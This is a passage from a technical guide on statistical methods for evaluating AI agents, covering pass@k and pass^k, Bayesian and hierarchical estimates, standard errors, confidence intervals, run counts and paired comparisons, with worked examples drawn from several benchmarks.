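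To get a single estimate for k greater than n, an evaluator must assume a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) argues that the usual curve-fitting methods predict poorly from few samples and that carefully modelling how the data arise works substantially better. It favours a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Singh and Singh tested forecasts that make this assumption on four problem sets. On three of them, the forecast failure rate was 4.5% to 29% above the top of their reference interval. On the fourth, grade-school mathematics, it was at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the remaining failures there came from one problem that the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, and a smooth curve is likely to miss a single outlier.

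Milletarì and Kundu also cite Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation Is an Assumption*, which covers the limits of forecasting pass@k beyond the number of trials run. A forecast of pass@10 from five trials depends on an assumed distribution. It can still be useful, but the evaluator should label it as a forecast and name the distribution.

### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, object to pass@k even when k is small enough. They argue that with few trials it often gives unstable and potentially misleading rankings of models, and they propose to estimate the underlying success probability instead. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what success probabilities seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the outcomes to get a *posterior*. If the prior treats all probabilities as equally likely, the posterior mean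 for a task with c passes in n trials is

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

A task with no passes in five trials gets 14% instead of 0%, and a task with five passes gets 86% instead of 100%. These estimates seem more sensible. The average for the worked example falls only from 54% to 53%.

With this prior and equal numbers of trials, the new score rises whenever the plain average rises, so both rank agents in the same order. The method adds a rule for deciding when two agents really differ and a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior and the model are right.

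It estimates success on one attempt, so it does not replace pass@k or pass^k, which describe success over k attempts. An evaluator can also compute a posterior for p^k. Scorio, the software from Hariri's group, does this, but it rejects any k above the number of trials. With the same flat prior, the posterior mean of pass^5 in the worked example is 22%, compared with 30% from the unbiased estimator. The posterior mean is lower because the flat prior treats a task that passed all five trials as probably somewhat unreliable, although most tasks in this data set pass almost always or almost never. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues instead learn the prior from the results on all the tasks together, which should suit such data better. With only five trials per task, the choice of prior clearly matters, so a report that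 uses one should state it.

### Weights, unequal trials and partial credit

Unequal numbers of trials can distort a pooled average, and they can also leave some tasks with too few trials to estimate pass@k or pass^k. If crashes leave one task with three valid trials, its pass^5 has no unbiased estimate. The evaluator can run replacement trials, lower k to 3 for the whole benchmark, or drop the task. Dropping the task is the worst option if long, difficult tasks crash more often, because the remaining tasks are then easier on average than the full benchmark.

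Weighting tasks equally and weighting groups of tasks equally can also give different averages. Suppose 30 of the 40 tasks in the worked example come from one software project, with an average of 60%, and 10 come from another, with an average of 36%. Weighting tasks equally gives 54%, and weighting projects equally gives 48%. In Thinkingbox, the five business areas have between 98 and 104 tasks each, so the choice hardly matters, and the two averages for Opus 5 are 66.5% and 66.7%.

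Weighting tasks by actual use can change which model scores higher. Opus 5 succeeded in 50% of trials on the travel tasks, and GPT-5.4 in 68%. If half of a company's requests are about travel and the rest are spread evenly over the other four areas, the weighted averages are 60% for Opus 5 and 66% for GPT-5.4, which reverses their order.

Partial credit changes what the average means. A grader that checks two conditions can award half a point when only one holds. These scores can validly be averaged, but an average of 54% might come from an agent that gets halfway through almost every task and finishes hardly any. pass@k and pass^k need each trial to be a pass or a fail, so the evaluator has to set a threshold first. Li and colleagues give no partial credit, so a trial passes only if every check succeeds. That seems right for a refund, where sending the correct amount to the wrong customer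 shouldn't earn half credit. Hariri and colleagues' method accepts graded outcomes directly. The evaluator sorts trials into categories, such as wrong action, no action and correct action, and assigns each a weight based on a judgment of how good or bad that result is. Changing the weights can change how agents rank.

### Reporting consistency beside accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. According to Milletarì and Kundu's summary, it found that gains in capability need not bring comparable gains in reliability. If so, an accuracy figure can't replace a reliability figure, and evaluators should publish both. Results from Thinkingbox support this for consistency. Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar average success rates, 58% and 57%, but the share of tasks passed in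 all 20 trials is 13 points below the average for Astra and 44 points below it for Kimi-K3.

Consistency is of little use by itself, because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly consistent. In the worked example, 22 of the 40 tasks had the same outcome in all five trials, but 10 of those were failures. pass^k avoids this problem by counting only repeated success, but it combines accuracy and consistency in one number, so it needs to be reported with average success.

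The measured consistency also depends on what varied between trials. In Thinkingbox, as in τ-bench, the simulated user's wording differs from trial to trial, so pass^20 partly measures how well an agent copes with that. But the user always cooperates and keeps the same goal, so pass^20 doesn't measure how the agent handles customers who misremember an order number or change their minds. Milletarì and Kundu add that success rates cannot replace evaluating how severe the failures are. An agent that fails one trial in 20 by leaving a support ticket open gets the same pass^20 as one that fails one in 20 by cancelling the wrong customer's insurance.

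## Computing the standard error and the interval

The same variance formula gives both standard errors in the worked example, 2.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.4 points for generalized accuracy. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

### The variance of an average over tasks

An evaluator draws M tasks from a population and runs N trials of each. Task i has a true success probability p_i, and if its trials are independent, the observed pass rate has a chance error with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/N. The probabilities p_i also differ from task to task, so they have a variance of their own. The two variances simply add, because the chance error averages zero on hard and easy tasks alike. Averaging over M independent tasks divides the sum by M:

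variance = B/M + W/(M × N)

B, the between-task variance, is the variance of p_i over the population of tasks. W, the average within-task variance, is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i). Milletarì and Kundu derive this result from the law of total variance, as does Miller (2024) in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Generalized accuracy needs both terms. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so only W/(M × N) remains.

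To estimate W, the evaluator multiplies each task's pass rate by its failure rate, averages the products over the tasks, and multiplies that average by N/(N − 1). This last factor, 5/4 here, corrects for outcomes lying closer to their own average than to the true probability. The estimate is 0.110, so the standard error is √(0.110/200), or 2.3 points.

The 40 observed pass rates have a variance of 0.165. That includes the chance error left after five trials, 0.110/5 = 0.022, so B is about 0.143. The standard error for generalized accuracy includes both terms, so it uses the full 0.165, and √(0.165/40) gives the 6.4 points. To compute it, the evaluator averages the trials of each task, takes the standard deviation of the 40 averages and divides by √40. Miller recommends this task-level method for repeated answers to the same questions. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws and numerous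 enough for the average to be roughly normal. The five trials of a task need not be independent of each other, because each task contributes only one number.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task variance only | 2.3 points | 49–59% | Benchmark accuracy |
| Spread of the 40 task rates | 6.4 points | 41–67% | Generalized accuracy |
| 200 independent draws | 3.5 points | 47–61% | Neither |

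The last row applies the formula for a single task, √(0.54 × 0.46/200), to all 200 trials at once. This is the easiest calculation, but it is wrong for both targets. The result is too large for benchmark accuracy, because it counts stable differences between tasks as random variation, and too small for generalized accuracy, because it treats five trials of one task as five separate tasks.

The second error gets worse with more trials per task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 trials of each task, the pooled calculation gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. As they increased the trials to 100 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, although there were still only 20 tasks.

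### What 200 trials are worth

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

B / (B + W) = 0.143 / 0.253 ≈ 0.56

It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two trials of the same randomly drawn task. A value of 0 means that all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and a value of 1 means that every trial of a task ends the same way.

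With the intraclass correlation, the evaluator can compute an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials, each of a different task, that would give the same precision for generalized accuracy:

200 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.564) ≈ 61

So the 200 trials give about as much information about generalized accuracy as 61 tasks tried once each. More trials of the same 40 tasks could never raise this number above 40/0.564, or about 71.

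Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance. Take a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time, and B rises to 1/4 while W falls to zero. With one trial per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. With many trials per question, the variance per question could fall to nearly 1/12 at the original temperature, but it stays at 1/4 at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

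### Tasks that come in families

The task-level method fails when tasks are related, such as when several issues come from the same software project. An agent that misunderstands how a project runs its tests may fail all of that project's tasks. If there are ten such tasks, their failures provide closer to one independent observation than ten.

The remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which Miller adopts from the social sciences. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each task's pass rate and adds up these differences within each family. The evaluator then squares each family's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. If pass rates in a family tend to be above or below average together, the family totals are larger and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the differences tend to cancel and the result is close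 to the ordinary standard error.

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about only 588 passages. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage than DROP, it rose from 0.46 to only 0.51.

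In the worked example, suppose the 40 tasks came from ten projects with four tasks each, and the pass rates of any two tasks from the same project had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and the standard error would be 8.8 points instead of 6.4. Repeated trials of the same task also form a cluster. Applying the clustered formula to the 200 single outcomes, with each task as a cluster of five, gives a standard error of 6.3 points, nearly the same as the task-level result of 6.4.

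The method assumes that the families are independent, and it needs many of them. If all 40 tasks came from two projects, the formula would still produce a number, but two projects are too few to show how much projects vary. It would be better to limit the claim to those two projects.

### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with repeated random draws from the data. The evaluator draws 40 tasks from the 40 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all five of its trials. The evaluator averages the pass rates, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This method works with unequal numbers of trials and with any dependence between trials of a task. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes this version for models that answer several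 prompts per item. In the worked example, the standard error is 6.3 points.

The uncertainty the interval covers depends on what the evaluator redraws. Redrawing the 200 outcomes without regard to tasks gives the useless 3.5 points. Keeping the 40 tasks fixed and redrawing five trials within each one gives the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, but the result is 2.1 points instead of 2.3 because this method omits the 5/4 correction. With only one trial per task, the same method would give zero.

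*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that, for agents that operate computer applications, redrawing only the trials greatly understates the uncertainty. It proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the scenarios within each application, then the environment settings if these vary, then the trials. The applications stay fixed, so the interval applies to new scenarios in the same applications but not to other applications.

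*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that redrawing at both levels gives more conservative results than redrawing whole clusters. In the worked example, redrawing tasks and then trials gives 6.7 points, which is more conservative because the spread of the observed pass rates already includes the chance variation from the five trials, and redrawing the trials adds it again.

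For a plain average over many tasks, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary. It is useful for summaries with no convenient formula, such as the ratio of pass^5 to average success. With few tasks, its intervals tend to be too narrow. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items and found this problem in nearly all settings. A variant called the smooth bootstrap performed well on scores that were not simply pass or fail, but its intervals became too wide as the number of items grew. Arawjo's published tests cover one run per item, so they don't show how a bootstrap over 40 tasks with five trials each behaves, but they are a reason not to rely on it when the task-level formula is sufficient.

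### Mixed models and hierarchical Bayesian models

The methods so far make no assumption about the shape of the distribution of task difficulties. A *generalized linear mixed model* does. It describes each task's success probability on the scale of log-odds:

log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = a + u_i

Here a represents the agent's ability, and u_i represents how much easier or harder task i is than usual. The model assumes that the u_i follow a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown spread. Software finds the values of a and the spread that make the recorded outcomes most likely. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the success probability over the distribution of difficulties. Converting a alone into a probability would give the success rate on a typical task, which usually differs from generalized accuracy.

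If several agents attempt the same tasks, each agent gets its own a, and they can share the u_i. With the extra assumptions, the evaluator can estimate each task's difficulty and split the variance into B and W. The normal distribution is a doubtful choice when a benchmark contains broken tasks. A task that no agent can pass has log-odds of minus infinity, and a few such tasks can inflate the estimated spread for all the others.

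A *hierarchical Bayesian model* adds prior distributions for the unknown quantities and produces a posterior distribution for each. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), aimed in particular at evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its levels can include repeats, tasks, subject areas and models. Before looking at the data, the evaluator chooses the model and its priors and checks that they imply plausible results. The software then draws thousands of samples from the posterior, in four separate chains, because it can't calculate the posterior directly. The evaluator has to check that the chains agree before reading off averages and intervals.

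Such models estimate each task's success probability partly from its own trials and partly from those of the other tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simple version in which the success probabilities follow a beta distribution. A beta distribution with the worked example's average and intraclass correlation is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0 or 1. With this distribution, the estimated success probability is 7% for a task with no passes in five trials and 94% for one with five passes. The flat prior gave 14% and 86% because it did not use the other tasks' results.

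How much the priors matter depends on the number of units at each level. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was halfway between the two areas, the same as an equal-weight average, and its interval was much wider than the one from pooling. The wide interval seems more realistic than the very narrow pooled one, but with only two subject areas it must depend heavily on the prior for how much areas differ.

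### Two comparisons of methods

Keller and colleagues applied simpler calculations and a mixed model to 22 language models on three sets of questions. The simplest calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, it gave intervals much wider than necessary because it includes the differences between questions. For generalized accuracy, it was valid but imprecise. A calculation that used several trials per question narrowed the interval, and the mixed model narrowed it further. All three gave similar point estimates. In the worked example, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 6.4 points with repeated trials and would be 7.9 with one trial per task.

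A narrower interval is an improvement only if the extra assumptions hold. NIST says that mixed models produced similar estimates with less uncertainty when well specified, and that they offer some ways to check the assumptions. They also separate variation between trials of the same question from variation between questions, which an average hides. For example, the tested AI models scored roughly 83% on two groups of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Results varied more between trials of the same question, and less between questions, when the models judged whether an argument was logically valid than when they solved word problems about small tables. Extra trials would therefore reduce the error more for the logic questions.

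All three of NIST's benchmarks consist of questions, not agent tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, includes an agent benchmark. It compares naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a bootstrap of whole clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The naive intervals and the single-item bootstrap ignore the structure of the data and gave biased estimates, which can make two models look significantly different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates, and their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

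The result supports hierarchical models where data are scarce and unevenly spread, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. When data are few, a prior keeps an estimate stable even if it pulls the estimate toward the wrong value, and nobody knows the true values on a real benchmark. The paper's models are implemented in the HiBayES package, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful. The bias the paper describes also need not arise in a balanced design. In the worked example, every task has five trials, so the plain average is unbiased and only its standard error can be wrong. For data like these, the task-level method seems sufficient. A mixed or Bayesian model is worth the extra work when the trials are uneven, the tasks have several levels of grouping, or the evaluator wants estimates for single tasks.

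### The standard error of pass@k and pass^k

For generalized accuracy, the task-level method also works for pass@k and pass^k. The evaluator estimates pass@k or pass^k for each task, takes the standard deviation of the 40 estimates and divides it by √40 to get the standard error.

| Summary | Estimate | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 54% | 6.4 points |
| pass@2 | 65% | 6.7 points |
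| pass^2 | 43% | 6.8 points |
| pass@5 | 75% | 6.9 points |
| pass^5 | 30% | 7.3 points |

A claim about exactly these 40 tasks needs the chance error of each task's estimate. Milletarì and Kundu give it for the unbiased estimator of pass^k:

variance = Σ w_r (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

w_r = C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)

Two sets of k trials used by the estimator are correlated if they share trials, and w_r is the probability that two random sets share exactly r trials. For pass@k, the evaluator replaces p with 1 − p. A task with a true success probability of 60% has a pass^2 of 36%, and the estimate from five trials has a standard error of 27 points. To get the standard error for the whole benchmark, the evaluator adds the variances of the 40 tasks, takes the square root and divides by 40.

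Because p is unknown, evaluators usually substitute the observed pass rate. The formula then gives a variance of zero for a task that passes none or all of its five trials, as if the evaluator knew the probability exactly. But five failures in five trials are compatible with any success probability up to about 52%, the upper end of a 95% exact interval.

In the worked example, 22 of the 40 tasks show this false certainty. For average success, the total is still right on average, because the factor 5/4 compensates for the tasks that happen to show no variation. The formula for pass^k has no such correction when the evaluator plugs in observed rates. The 12 tasks with five passes then add nothing to the standard error of pass^5, although a task with a true success probability of 90% will often pass all five trials and has a pass^5 of only 59%. On these 40 tasks, the observed rates give a standard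 error of 3.2 points for pass^5, while the beta distribution fitted to all the tasks gives about 4.2.

### Few trials

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but they found that it usually underestimates the uncertainty dramatically on small ones.

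An agent with a true success probability of 90% on a task will pass all of ten trials about 35% of the time. When it does, the observed failure rate is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which misses the true value. Across all possible results, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 65% of the time, a percentage statisticians call the interval's *coverage*.

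The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate success probability p instead of the observed rate. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For ten passes in ten trials, it runs from 72% to 100%. The *exact interval*, which Clopper and Pearson introduced, doesn't use the normal approximation. It contains every p for which a result at least as high as the observed one and a result at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. Its coverage is never below 95% but often well above, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. A *Bayesian interval* takes the middle 95% of the posterior, and with a flat prior it resembles the Wilson interval.

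In 2026, AISI let models attack a simulated computer network, called a test range. One model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Coverage at p = 90%, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2–58% | 30–90% | 100–100% | 65% |
| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 72–100% | 93% |
| Exact | 7–65% | 26–88% | 69–100% | 99% |
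| Bayesian, flat prior | 11–61% | 31–83% | 72–100% | 93% |

The success rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of p = 0.37 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, given nine successes in 20 attempts and two equally capable versions. The ten attempts of each version are therefore compatible with no improvement and also with a large one. With flat priors, the posterior probability that the later version has the higher success rate is 90%. That sounds far stronger than p = 0.37, but the two numbers measure different things. The 90% also assumes that an improvement and a decline were equally likely at the start, so someone who expects newer versions to be better could reasonably put it higher. Hariri and colleagues would declare a difference only if the two intervals did not overlap, so under their rule this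 comparison remains open.

All of the attempts were on one range, so there is no estimate of B from which to say anything about other networks.

In Arawjo's simulations, the Wilson interval performed best for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software prints no statistics below 15 items, which would exclude the AISI results, but that cutoff is partly a design choice. For a 30% pass rate over ten attempts, an interval from 11% to 60% fairly represents the uncertainty, and reporting it is more useful to readers than reporting 30% alone.

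The Wilson and normal intervals are nearly the same for the worked example's generalized accuracy. Wilson's formula, with the effective sample size of 61 in place of 200, gives 42–66%, and the normal approximation gives 41–67%. The choice would matter more if the score were near 0% or 100%, where the normal interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

### When nothing happened

Suppose the evaluator searches the 200 traces for a rare and harmful action, such as deleting a customer's records, and finds none. The estimated rate and its plug-in standard error are both zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each trial has probability p of the action, the probability that it occurs in none of 200 independent trials is (1 − p)^200. This falls to 5% at p = 1.5%, which is therefore the one-sided upper 95% bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of trials. A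 two-sided exact 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is slightly higher, at 1.8%.

The bound of 1.5% applies to the average rate on these 40 tasks. It holds even if the agent is more likely to take the action on some tasks than on others, as long as repeated trials of the same task are independent. The bound can be far too low for tasks in general. In the worst case, the task completely determines whether the agent takes the action, so either all five trials of a task show it or none do. The evaluator then has 40 independent observations instead of 200, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/40, or 7.5% (7.2% without the approximation).

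The data can't show which bound is nearer the truth, because the intraclass correlation can't be estimated for an action that never occurred. Using the 0.56 from the pass rates would give 3/61, or about 5%, but there is no reason to expect deletions of records to cluster by task in the same way as passes. The cautious choice for a claim about new tasks is 7.5%. More trials of the same 40 tasks would not lower this bound, since in the worst case they only repeat the result of each task's first trial.

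## Comparing two agents and choosing how many trials to run

Suppose a second agent scores 60% on the 40 tasks of the worked example, where the first scored 54%. The second agent may be better, it may have had lucky trials, or these 40 tasks may happen to suit it. Whether the evaluator can tell these explanations apart depends on the number of tasks and trials, and on how they calculate the uncertainty of the difference between the scores.

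### How far one agent's score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary by chance by running the same agents repeatedly on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding (DeepSWE-preview), and a larger coding model, Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent, which they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. Each of the six resulting agents completed ten runs at its model's suggested temperature and ten at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 trials.

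| Model | Scaffold | Mean (SD) at suggested temperature | Mean (SD) at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

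Depending on the setting, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst. This range is hard to use for planning because it grows with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, so the standard deviations in the table (0.7 to 1.8 points) already imply ranges of about 2 to 5.5 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make any agent's score more stable, although a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, but did not significantly change Devstral-2's. An evaluator who lowers the temperature for repeatable results may get scores that vary just as much and don't reflect how the agent performs in normal use.

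The gaps between pass@5 and pass^5 were much larger than the differences between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from one attempt to five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

These results come from three open-weight models on one benchmark of Python repairs. Many commercial agents shorten or summarise the conversation as it grows. Neither scaffold does this, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave its effect to future work. A stronger agent that passes most tasks every time would also vary less. The standard deviation of 1.5 points is therefore a reasonable first guess for a similar test, until the evaluator has their own figure from a few runs.

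### From a gain to a number of runs

If two agents' scores each have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator runs each agent n times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With one run each and σ = 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.1 points. An agent that is truly 2 points better would score lower in about one such comparison in six.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

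n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent, or 4,500 trials per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs, or 18,000 trials. Across the standard deviations Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 to 51 runs. The formula assumes normally distributed scores. The data were compatible with this assumption in 11 of the 12 settings, though ten runs are enough to reveal only a large departure from normality.

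Large differences can be detected without many trials. Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, and one run in each would have shown the gap.

These run counts apply to benchmark accuracy, because σ describes repeated runs over the same 500 tasks. They can be far too low for generalized accuracy. Suppose the gap between two agents' true success probabilities varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited runs, 500 tasks would leave a standard error of 0.9 points. Detecting a 2-point gain requires a standard error of 0.7 points, which would take about 800 tasks.

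### Subtracting task by task

In a paired comparison, both agents attempt the same tasks. The evaluator subtracts one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and averages the differences. This average equals the difference between the two overall scores, so pairing changes only the standard error.

Some tasks are hard for every agent. If a_i and b_i are the two agents' pass rates on task i, each can be written as that agent's overall average, plus an effect of the task that both agents share, plus an effect peculiar to that agent on that task, plus chance. Subtracting b_i from a_i cancels the shared effect. In terms of variances,

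Var(a_i − b_i) = Var(a_i) + Var(b_i) − 2 Cov(a_i, b_i)

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to do poorly on the same tasks. An unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance term, so it overstates the uncertainty by counting the shared variation in task difficulty twice, once in each agent's variance.

Here is an invented example with six tasks and five trials of each:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
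|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Agent B | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Difference | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 | −20 | 10 |

The six differences have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the standard error of their average is 21/√6 = 8.6 points. Treating the rows as unrelated gives a standard error of 23 points. An unpaired experiment, with a separate set of tasks for each agent, would therefore need about seven times as many tasks per agent for the same precision. With only six tasks, the 95% interval for the paired result extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from −12 to 32 points. The result is inconclusive because this interval includes zero.

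For the agents that scored 60% and 54%, if the second agent's pass rates vary across tasks as much as the first's and the two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the gap for new tasks is 9.1 points unpaired and 5.0 paired. The paired standard error gives the 6-point gap an interval from −4 to 16. Pairing lowers the smallest gap the evaluator could detect with 80% power from 25 points to 14, which is still large.

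For benchmark accuracy, pairing makes no difference because the tasks are fixed, so their difficulty doesn't contribute to the standard error. The two agents' variances add, which gives the difference a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.3²) = 3.3 points. A gap of 6 points also falls just short of significance here.

Pairing requires only per-task results from both agents on the same version of each task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) also advises comparing outcomes item by item. If the tasks come in families, the evaluator should apply the clustered standard error to the differences.

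With one trial per task, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If just one agent passes on n₁ tasks and just the other on n₂, the test statistic is

(|n₁ − n₂| − 1)² / (n₁ + n₂)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, 40 are passed only by the first agent and 25 only by the second. The first leads by 3 points, but the statistic is 14²/65 = 3.0, so the lead could be chance. McNemar's test does not suit repeated trials when the claim is about new tasks, because entering five trials of a task as five separate pairs repeats the error of counting 200 trials as 200 tasks. The average of the task differences handles them correctly.

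### What a published gap covers

Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox's 104 banking-support tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The base model scored 0.479 (standard error 0.030) and the trained model scored 0.624 (standard error 0.034). They report a difference of 0.145 with a standard error of 0.012. An unpaired calculation would give a standard error of √(0.030² + 0.034²) = 0.045, nearly four times as large.

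Pairing could explain the smaller number, but so could leaving out the variation between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu write that they propagated the errors through their framework, without giving the calculation for the gap. Their other figures allow a check, assuming the 20 trials per task that Li and colleagues ran for the benchmark. For the base model:

- The variance of single outcomes is 0.479 × 0.521 = 0.250.
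- The standard error of 0.030 implies that the task pass rates have a variance of 104 × 0.030² = 0.094.
- The remaining 0.156, corrected by 20/19, is the within-task variance of 0.164. Dividing by 104 × 20 trials and taking the square root gives a chance error of 0.009.

The same steps give a standard error of 0.008 for the trained model, and combining the two standard errors gives 0.012 for the gap. The calculation also reproduces the published standard errors of the gap in the other four business areas. The 0.012 therefore almost certainly covers only variation between runs.

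The results for individual tasks also suggest that 0.012 leaves out variation between tasks. If it included that variation, the 104 observed gaps would have a standard deviation of about 12 points around their average of 14.5, and only about a tenth of the tasks would have got worse. Instead, 28 got worse, 69 improved and 7 stayed the same.

If the standard error of 0.012 covers only run-to-run variation, the result supports the claim that training raised the success rate on these 104 tasks by 12 to 17 points. If it also covers variation between tasks, the same interval would apply to banking-support tasks in general. The correct standard error for new tasks is probably between 0.012 and 0.045, and could be calculated from the full task-by-task results. Even at 0.045, the gain is more than three standard errors from zero, so it seems safe to claim an improvement on similar new tasks, but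 its size could be anything from 6 to 23 points.

The distinction matters more for the 98 retail tasks, where the gap is 0.039. The published standard error is 0.008, so the gain on these tasks is clear. For new retail tasks, the unpaired standard error is 0.059, which is larger than the gap. That worst-case figure is probably much too high, because 45 retail tasks improved and only 16 got worse, a split that would be very unlikely if gains and losses were equally common among such tasks. The counts support the claim that gains outnumber losses, but they don't measure the average gain.

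### Dividing 200 trials between tasks and repeats

An evaluator who can afford 200 trials has to choose between many tasks and many trials of each. The variance for generalized accuracy is B/M + W/(M × N), where M × N is the total number of trials. If the total is fixed at 200, the second term is the same for every division, and only the number of tasks M affects the result. With the worked example's variances (B = 0.143 and W = 0.110):

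| Tasks × trials | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | 8.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 40 × 5 | 6.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 × 2 | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 × 1 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |

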